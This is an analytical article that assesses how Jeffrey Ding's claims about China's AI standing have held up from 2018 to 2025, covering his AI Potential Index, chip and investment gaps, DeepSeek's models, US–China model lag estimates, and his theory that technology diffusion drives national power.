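# How Jeffrey Ding's assessments of China's AI standing have held up, 2018–2025

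## Background and the 2018 index that put China at half the US level

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies shift power between countries, especially artificial intelligence (AI) in China. He began this work at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre, and then held a fellowship at Stanford University before joining George Washington. He also publishes ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. An early issue included part of a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature. The translators later completed the translation as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

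Since 2018 Ding has argued that outsiders overrate China's strength in AI. He began with an index of inputs, moved on to comparisons of research and models, and then turned to how slowly technology spreads through China's economy, a weakness he calls a "diffusion deficit". The comparisons of research and models were the subject of testimony to a US congressional commission in 2019, and of renewed dispute after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in 2025. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* defines innovation capacity as a state's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread and adopt such advances across the economy. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, find uses in most industries and need complementary changes before they bring benefits.

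A national AI plan issued in July 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, prompted Ding's first assessment. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its output target for the core AI industry rose from 150 billion yuan (about $22.5 billion) in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan in 2030. Press reports of an AI arms race multiplied that year. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, urged the US government to respond with its own strategy.

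Ding's claims since then are descriptions, forecasts or theories, and each kind needs a different test. Descriptions should be judged by evidence from about the time he made them, and forecasts by later events. Theories assert lasting causes, which a few years of evidence can strengthen or weaken but seldom settle. Each dated claim below is classified as one of the three and rated right, partly right, wrong or undecided as of December 2026.

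### How Ding built the index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) listed the belief that China was winning an AI arms race as one of four myths about the country, and countered it with his AI Potential Index (AIPI). The index estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean that one country completely controlled the technology. Because capability is hard to measure, Ding measured inputs. He chose one to three proxies for each of four drivers of AI development and expressed each proxy as a share of the world total.

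| Driver | Proxy | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of world semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing of FPGA chip-makers, 2017 | $34.4 million (7.6%) | $192.5 million (42.4%) |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 1.4 billion (20.0%) | 416.7 million (5.5%) |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 39,200 (13.1%) | 78,700 (26.2%) |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
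| Commercial AI sector | Share of the world's AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | $2.6 billion (6.6%) | $17.2 billion (43.4%) |
| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and AAAI is one of the leading academic conferences on AI. Ding averaged the proxies within each driver and then averaged the four drivers with equal weight:

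China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9)/4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1)/4 = 33

China therefore stood at about half the US level (53% before rounding), and the rest of the world held the remaining half of the total. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* reported the result and quoted Ding's remark that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown". The headline claimed more than the index supports, because a country with half the phones, researchers and funding of another does not necessarily produce AI that is half as good.

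### How much the result depends on Ding's choices

Three tests show how far the ratio moves when the ingredients change. They are this reference's own arithmetic on Ding's figures.

The first concerns data, the only driver in which China led. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, had argued that data was the ultimate driver and that China's lead in it would outweigh its weaknesses. If data weighs *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, China's weighted total is 20*w* + 48.5 and the US total is 5.5*w* + 124.6. The two are equal when *w* = 76.1/14.5, or about 5.2. Ding wrote "over four times", which is true but understates how much weight Qi Lu's argument requires. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x* and divided the other three by the same factor, which gives *x* ≈ 2.29. The relative weight of data is *x* squared, again about 5.2, but Ding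 treated 2.29 as "more than 2" and so arrived at "over four".

If data drops out altogether, China has 48.5 against 124.6 on the remaining drivers, about 39% of the US level.

Changing how the commercial driver is measured has the opposite effect. With 2017 startup funding as the only proxy, China's commercial score rises from 25.9 to 48 and the US score falls from 41.1 to 38, which raises China's overall score to about 71% of the US level. The same table can therefore put China anywhere from two-fifths to seven-tenths of the US level, depending on choices for which Ding had no firm basis. However, only an extreme weight on data changes which country comes first.

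Some of the proxies are weak. Ding used phones because he had projections of China's share of world data but could find none for the United States. The World Bank series behind the figure counts subscriptions, which is why the US total exceeds the country's population. The two percentages also imply different world totals, about 7.0 billion and 7.6 billion, but this hardly matters because using the larger total lowers China's share only to about 18.5%. A bigger problem is that phone subscriptions don't measure how much data a person generates or which companies may use it. Ding noted that a better measure would include data quality and the reach of multinational companies. He also cited an estimate that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans, so the phone figures could overstate or understate China's share of the data.

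Chip market share is a similarly rough guide to computing power for AI. The 2015 figure covers all semiconductors and measures who makes chips, not who runs AI on them. The FPGA proxy is based on four companies, two in each country. Neither figure isolates graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers mainly used to train AI systems. Ding reported elsewhere in the study that four of the ten largest US chip-makers specialised in GPUs and none of the ten largest Chinese ones did, so a score for GPUs alone would probably have put China lower.

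The index also assumes that every input matters equally, although Ding cited a survey in which AI experts reached no consensus on how important each one is. Averaging lets a surplus of one input make up for a shortage of another, but a developer with plenty of data and no chips cannot train a model.

The figures also cover different periods. The investment figure is a five-year total and the startup figure covers a single year, while the FPGA figures, though labelled 2017, appear to include all the money each company had raised since its launch. Single-year figures can change sharply, as when China's share of world startup funding rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Analysts trying to measure the same thing also disagreed. Ding took China's 6.6% share of AI investment from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body, but he also reported another Chinese count, over an unstated period,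 that put the share at 33%.

Ding had already acknowledged much of this. He called the index a "first-cut estimate", told readers that relative sizes mattered more than the specific numbers, and named things that no proxy captured, such as exceptional research talent. The index describes the years from 2012 to 2017 and was not a forecast, though Ding suggested that anyone who wanted to project a trend could add scores for past years. He thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about China's long-term path.

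The estimate that China was at about half the US level in early 2018 is partly right. The evidence for a US lead was good, but that ratio was one value in a wide range. The claim that China trailed in every driver except data is also partly right. It holds for hardware, research and the commercial sector as a whole, but phone subscriptions cannot show which country led in data.

Two of the report's looser predictions are undecided. Ding thought that data might matter less in future because AI systems might need less ready-made data and could learn in simulations, for example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that synthetic data still does not replace real data in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, though better data and improvements to later stages show promise. Ding also thought that AI might be the first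 technology in which China set the international standards. He wrote this shortly after a Huawei director had won the chair of a new international committee on AI standards, and he gave no date or measure for the prediction.

### Chips and computing power since 2018

In the most important forecast of his 2018 report, Ding concluded that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". Chinese factories then met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and American and European governments had begun to obstruct Chinese purchases of foreign chip companies.

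More than eight years later, the gap remains very large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power in 2026 than Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030. Their estimate multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh of the computing throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main obstacle is manufacturing. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC cannot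 pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner TSMC.

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Huawei's older Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100, which is higher than Somala and Bye's rating for the newer 950. The per-chip ratio evidently depends on the method, but a discrepancy of that size is far too small to close a 25-fold gap. Cottier and Bye also estimated the computing power Huawei has installed at a site in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate its power capacity and sales estimates to work out which chips it contains. The site, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre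 in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

China does not depend on Chinese chips alone. Its companies also buy foreign ones, legally and through smugglers, and rent computing power abroad, and estimates of the country's share of world AI computing power differ according to which of these the analysts include:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from a research group that tracks AI computing, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. Smuggled chips are not in the count.
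- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share of AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made there, against 72% for the United States.
- Epoch AI found 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in China in May 2025, and about three-quarters in the United States.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, or 14% of a world total of about 20 million, once remote access to foreign data centres counts as well.

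Smuggling is the largest unknown. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million, is less than a quarter of the world total. Ding's 2018 hardware scores favoured the United States by about eight to one, and the ratio for computing power installed since 2022 is about seven to one. The two measures are too different to establish a trend, but neither suggests that China has caught up.

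Ding left supercomputers out of the index because their link to AI was speculative, and that decision has held up well. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 168, which Ding took as a sign of China's potential to catch up in AI hardware. If he had averaged them in as a third hardware proxy, the US lead on that driver would have shrunk from about eight to one to about three to one.

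The best evidence of catching up comes from China's home market. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on The Register. This is the company's own claim, and export controls had pushed Nvidia out of much of that market. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists*, found that demand exceeded supply but that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei will start selling its next model, the Ascend 960, in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still placed the company behind Nvidia's top products.

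Electricity and buildings constrain China less. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China has over two-fifths of the American capacity, a much higher proportion than for AI computing power, though the count includes data centres that do no AI work.

Ding's hardware forecast is right so far, but it was cautious. "May take a long time" would have been hard to refute within a few years, and it is still unclear whether China will ever catch up. In 2018 he cited the blocked acquisitions and a US ban on selling certain Intel processors to China, which were only part of the cause, since much broader controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment came later.

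### Investment then and now

Investment has shifted more than any other part of the index. In Ding's figures for 2012–2016, American AI companies raised 6.6 times as much as Chinese ones. In 2017 Chinese startups moved ahead, with 48% of world funding compared with 38% for American startups. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies that year and China had 161, slightly fewer than Britain. The six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

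The three investment series use different definitions, so their multiples are not comparable, but the change of direction is too large for those differences to explain. Much of the gap is recent. From 2013 to 2025 the United States attracted $757.3 billion of investment and China $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than six to one. In 2025 alone, American private investment grew by 160% and Chinese by 32%.

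The figure most favourable to China in the 2018 index was also the least durable. It put Chinese startup funding at 71% of the US level, based on 2017, an exceptional year. Ding averaged it with two other proxies for the commercial sector, which limited the distortion. He also warned that speculative over-investment could bring boom and bust in China, and it is still unclear whether he was right. China's share of private AI investment was under 4% in 2025, but faster growth in America can explain a falling share without any bust in China.

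Private investment figures leave out government guidance funds, which Ding described at some length in 2018 and through which Chinese authorities invest in favoured industries. In 2016 these funds aimed to raise about $500 billion across all sectors, more than private funds raised, although none of the 911 existing funds had yet made a successful exit from an investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that whole sum to China's private total for 2013–2025 would raise China from 17% of the American total to about 42%, but the calculation is crude because the periods differ and some money may be counted twice.

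## Comparisons of research, software and language models, 2019–2023, and the test set by DeepSeek

In June 2019 Ding moved from a single index to separate comparisons. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, that people used "AI" for anything "from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms", so talk of a country's AI strength often had no clear meaning. He therefore broke national capability down by research inputs and outputs, by layer of the AI industry, and by subfield. He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI (testimony in *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, 2019).

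| Comparison | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | AI patent applications later filed in other countries too | 4% | 32% |
| Inputs and outputs | Citations of AI papers against the world average, 2016 | 15% below | 83% above |
| Inputs and outputs | Share of the world's AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Inputs and outputs | Companies among the top 20 for R&D spending in software and computer services, 2018 | 3 | 12 |
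| Industry layers | Share of AI open-source software mainly developed there | 13% | 66% |
| Subfields | Facial-recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | under 150 |
| Subfields | Military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned", 2003–2015 | under 100 | over 700 |

China already led in the number of AI papers and patents, so the first comparison depends on quality. Companies usually pay to protect a valuable invention in several countries, but few applicants did so for patents first filed in China. Ding also cited a study that found subsidies inflated Chinese patent counts by more than 20%.

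The talent figures depend on how "expert" is defined. In 2018 Ding used a count by the Chinese company Tencent that gave China half as many "AI experts" as the United States. In 2019 he described the same count as closer to "practitioners", who can apply existing tools, and kept "experts" for a much smaller group able to lead research. The 2% and 41% come from ElementAI, a Canadian company that used the narrower definition. If Ding had used them in the 2018 index, China would have scored 46% of the US level instead of 53%.

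Much of the American talent came from abroad. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who testified beside Ding, put the foreign-born share of the US AI workforce at about half and called the talent advantage "ours to lose". According to *The Sino-American tech race*, a magazine article, Chinese engineers made up 27% of the US-based experts presenting at the main AI conference in 2019, and China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers that year. This is compatible with Ding's citation averages for 2016, because a country that publishes far more papers can have more highly cited ones and still a lower average. But it makes those averages a poor guide to which country was producing the most important work by 2019. In 2023, Ding replied that such rankings tend to count journal articles, whereas AI researchers put much of their best work into conference papers. His evidence for a US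 lead in conference papers was a report from 2021. Ding's claim of a US lead in research quality is partly right, because he had good evidence for it on patents and experts but weaker evidence on papers.

In the second comparison, Ding separated the foundations of AI, such as the shared software that developers use, from the technologies and products built on them. Chinese startups were growing fast in those technologies and products, but most of the foundations were American. The 66% and 13% come from a Chinese government white paper whose contributors included Baidu and Huawei. The contributors had no motive to flatter the United States, though they may have had a motive to play up a weakness they wanted the state to pay to fix. Ding thought the weakness mattered because companies whose software others use find it easier to recruit, influence technical standards and win customers.

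The subfield comparison is the least consistent, because Ding relied on raw patent counts for facial recognition and military AI after warning against them. But subsidies of the size he cited could not explain China's six-to-one lead in facial recognition patents, and they would have narrowed the American lead in military patents.

He also said that American firms had "a sizeable lead" in self-driving cars. His only written support was an essay he co-authored in 2018. In his spoken remarks, he followed the claim with the military patent count, which stops in 2015 and has little to do with cars. Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China both now run driverless taxis. A fair test would compare their rides, safety and costs, but Ding named no measure, so the claim remains undecided.

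### The language-model claims of 2023

By 2023 the argument had narrowed to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models from 2020–2022, including some that worked with images. They interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs and recorded each model's size, training and hardware. In April 2023 they concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the West's.

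They gave two reasons. Chinese developers had released models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 within about a year of its announcement in May 2020, and several Chinese models had done well on Western benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record in 2021 on SuperGLUE, a test of English comprehension. But the survey also found signs of a shortage of computing power. Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model early, and Alibaba trained another model for 35 days instead of the planned 120.

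Two months later, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) gave a much harsher assessment in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, writing in Foreign Affairs that China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors in language models. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. Part of the change reflects timing, since the April survey stopped at the end of 2022 and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. They also no longer treated size as a rough proxy for performance, as the April survey had, and warned that a larger model is not necessarily a better one. Their example was WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3 only because its developers had added several models together.

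The essay's explanation for the lag had several parts:

- Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. The authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.
- They depended on American chips. Of the models in the survey, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones. The rest mostly gave no clear answer.
- Censorship made chatbots risky to release. Baidu launched Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and it gave canned answers to questions about Xi Jinping.
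- Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and a draft from April would have made developers answer for the accuracy of their training data.

The essay responded to American executives who warned that regulation would hand China the lead. It argued that Chinese developers already faced much tighter political and regulatory limits than American ones. In September, Ding (2023) repeated the argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He said the US lead "should endure" and that claims that regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

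Ding gave the senators another reason for the lag, a relative lack of high-quality Chinese text for training. In 2019, however, he had said that access to Chinese-language data might give China an advantage in language processing. Both can be true, since local data helps with Chinese-language products while the best general models need good text of every kind. But the change shows that the older subfield comparison was of little use for predictions about language models.

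Chinese regulation caused a brief delay. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes China's late start to heavy state requirements. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, but approvals later rose to 117.

### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek, which is financed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of a model's parts for each piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than an ordinary model of that size. In DeepSeek's tests it was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

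On 20 January 2025 the company followed it with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 four months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out how DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, from V3. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and coding where a program could check the result. Each answer earned a reward *r* for being correct and in the right format, and the training algorithm then scored it against the rest of its group:

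score = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, without any human examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added human-style examples and further training to make R1's output more readable. This record only partly fits the 2023 essay. OpenAI had started the new line of work, as the slipstream argument would predict, but DeepSeek found and published its own working method.

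V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million caused much of the excitement. The figure is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the final training run, including 2.664 million hours of pre-training. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. Because it is a rental estimate, it also doesn't measure what the company spent on staff or on buying its chips. It doesn't include R1-Zero and R1 either, whose training and data preparation took about 147,000 more hours, or roughly $0.3 million at the same price.

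The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million hours using standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its computing needs. Claims about how much cheaper V3 was are less reliable. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a figure of one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. V3 used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1, calculated from the numbers in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), although Meta used better chips. The final training run is also only part of any developer's expense. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open American model, describes repeated experiments and evaluations that pre-training hours do not include.

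DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could train a near-frontier model with far less computing power than Meta had used, but it did not show that a newcomer could do so for $6 million. Chips also still mattered. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the company's problem and that money never had been.

### How long China takes to catch up

Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model matching it. It scores capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If no gap exceeded 14 months, a Chinese model must have matched GPT-4 by about May 2024.

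| US model | Released | Chinese model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Unnamed, by about May 2024 | 14 months at most |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Full version of o1 | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3 (thinking version), July 2025 | 7 months |

The GPT-4o row uses SemiAnalysis's average of four benchmark results, which puts V3 just behind GPT-4o, at 94.1 to 95.5. In the o1 rows, the lag depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6, R1 at 139.3 and the full o1 at 142.7. R1's lag was a little over four months if measured from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But the first Chinese model to score clearly above the full o1 appears to be the July 2025 version of Qwen3.

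Other estimates for 2025 differ by several months, largely because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. In this comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

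The evidence for 2026 conflicts on whether China is still gaining. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models from any country at four months since January 2026, up from three in its October 2025 estimate. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest estimate, two to three months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which appeared to match American models only one to seven weeks older on benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, however, scaling01 argued that it had not quite caught up.

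Some observers had declared the race tied much earlier. Scientific American, summarising Stanford's 2025 AI Index, reported that the US lead in model quality had disappeared. The best Chinese models had been almost 20 percentage points behind on a broad test of knowledge in 2023, but had since caught up. However, once every leading model does well on a test, their scores on it are close together. On Epoch AI's wider index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

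Ding's claims that China was "not poised to overtake" the US (2019) and that US leadership "should endure" (2023) are therefore right so far, though he set no end date for either forecast. The related claim about regulation is also right so far, but it has hardly been tested because Congress did not pass the kind of broad AI law then under discussion.

"Years, not months" is wrong, and probably was when the essay appeared in June 2023. GPT-4 was then three months old, and a Chinese model matched it within another year. The phrase is also hard to defend if the lag is measured by the age of the American models that China's best could equal. By that measure, a lag of two or three years would put China in mid-2023 at about the level of GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao had reported Chinese models of similar scale, with strong benchmark results, as early as 2021. The gap of nearly 20 points shows that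 China was well behind in 2023, but the authors erred in converting that gap into time, relying heavily on the impressions of Chinese researchers.

The reasons they gave have held up better than the number. Chip shortages still limit Chinese labs. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said that serving customers took up most of their computing power and left little for long-term research. But the authors overestimated how long such limits would hold back a follower that could learn from published work and use its chips more efficiently.

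### Open-source software and open-weight models

Chinese companies have since become leaders in open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the Chinese open-weight models Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking score about 145, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores just under 140.

China's lead in downloadable models reverses the weakness Ding identified in 2019, but only for models. The white paper counted software for building AI, and the lead does not show that Chinese developers have replaced American programming tools. The advantages Ding attached to open-source software do carry over to models, since a developer who builds a product on Qwen becomes a user of Alibaba's work, just as Chinese developers had become users of Google's and Facebook's. Ding described 2018 correctly, but within six years his description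 was no longer a reliable guide to where China was weak in open AI.

### Rival forecasts

Ding was arguing against the common view that China was close to world leadership in AI. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), an interview with Ding, described this view as the conventional wisdom. Ding's example of the hype was *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. He later added *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a 2020 report by the political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt. According to Ding's article in China Leadership Monitor, the report emphasised China's growing strength in AI research.

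The most direct opposing forecast came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired. According to Ding's summary, the commission warned in its final report that China was poised to overtake the United States in producing new advances in AI, and cited breakthrough papers and investment in startups. China has not done so in language models. Schmidt was also wrong to say in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation", as the regulatory delays of 2023 showed.

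Other warnings were less specific but proved more accurate. In May 2023 the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called the US position "relatively precarious", which is too vague to score but fit the next two years better than the estimate of a two- or three-year gap. The clearest dated predictions were the targets in China's own plan. China missed the target of matching the most advanced countries by 2020, at least in language models, where it was still following GPT-3. The 2025 target of leading the world in some fields looks partly met, and open-weight models are the best example.

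## The historical case for judging countries by how widely they use a technology

The disputes over language models were about which country could build the best ones. Ding's larger argument is that, over several decades, a country gains more from using a major technology throughout its economy than from inventing it. He developed the argument in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), and then in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The theory has five steps:

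1. A general-purpose technology appears.
2. Several advanced countries can develop it, because no country can monopolise innovation in so broad a field.
3. One country spreads it through more industries than its rivals do. Its schools, universities and technical associations train many ordinary engineers to apply the technology. Ding calls these institutions skill infrastructure.
4. That country's productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades.
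5. Its economic power rises relative to theirs.

In *Transcript* (Kuo, 2025), a podcast interview, Ding said leadership is less about "who can create the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than about who can best connect them to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

The older explanation concerns leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries built on a major invention. A country that dominates such an industry early earns monopoly profits and pulls ahead. A book review published by the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising this view. The two accounts make different predictions:

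| | Leading-sector account | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Large gains soon after the invention | Gains build up over decades |
| Decisive phase | Early dominance of the new industry | Later spread to other industries |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Many industries |
| Most important skills | Those of leading scientists and inventors | Those of a broad base of engineers |

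### Britain, the United States and Japan

Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution lasted from about 1780 to 1840. The leading-sector account stresses cotton textiles, while Ding's thesis stresses iron. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, emphasises mechanisation and the factory system. According to the review, industrial output and total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) began to climb steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. This delay counts against the idea that cotton raised growth quickly, though it would also fit other explanations in which growth came late.

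Ding attributes Britain's lead to the average technical literacy of people who worked with machines, rather than to inventive talent. In an interview for The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said that France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. In his reply to four reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), he cited the mechanics' institutes and their night lectures as an example of the institutions behind this literacy.

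In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing and trained a wider base of mechanical engineers than Germany. Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates, but the United States used chemistry more widely. Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, that German universities dominated chemical research but failed to turn it into chemical engineering, the discipline that helped American industries apply that research.

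Electricity shows why such gains take time. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo but kept the old shafts and belts, and they gained little. Productivity rose only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Ding says in his thesis that both the United States and Germany overtook Britain in this period. If so, Germany's dominance of chemicals did not prevent its rise and may have helped it. The American case is therefore better evidence on why the United States outdid Germany than on why Britain fell behind both.

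Another problem is that someone who already knows which country won has some freedom to choose a technology that fits the theory. Ding names the steam engine, electricity and the computer as the three standard general-purpose technologies, one for each industrial revolution. Yet his thesis gives the main roles in the first two to iron and interchangeable manufacture. It also lists iron and steam power as candidates for both leading sectors and general-purpose technologies.

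Japan is the best test, because the two accounts predict different outcomes. Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it at one point, Ding told The New Bazaar. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and semiconductor components, so by the leading-sector account Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its catch-up stalled in the 1990s. American businesses adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones, especially in services, and the gap in computer use grew.

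Ding attributes part of the difference to training. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum, while American universities set their own. Restrictive immigration rules also cut Japan off from foreign software engineers, whom the United States attracted in large numbers.

The political scientist David Kang offered a simpler explanation. By his figures, Japan had about a third of the US population, so it would have needed three times the American income per person to match the US economy. Ding put the population at about half that of the US, which is more accurate. He replied that his measure of power combines the size of an economy with its efficiency, and that Japan's total output reached 71% of the American level in the early 1990s. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, but Kang is right that its smaller population made parity unlikely.

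Kang also blamed Japan's failure to carry out economic reforms, an argument Ding's reply did not address. Japan's economy grew by only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, and the stock and property crash of the early 1990s is another possible cause of that slow growth. Japan's case shows that leading in new industries was not enough to overtake the United States, but slow adoption of computers may not have been the main reason Japan stalled.

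### Evidence beyond the three cases

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of skill infrastructure from other differences between the countries. Ding did consider two alternative explanations, that foreign threats drive governments to modernise and that different kinds of capitalism suit different technologies. He also added a statistical chapter that compares software engineering skill infrastructure with computer use across a larger sample of countries. Wei and Solingen describe it as a test of whether the theory holds beyond the great powers, and Drezner counts the quantitative evidence in the book's favour.

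The chapter mainly tests the theory's third step, that broader skills lead to wider use. It relies on the historical cases for the later steps, from wider use to productivity and power. Even for the third step, cause and effect are hard to separate, since a rich country can afford both computers and computer science departments, and companies that use computers create demand for graduates.

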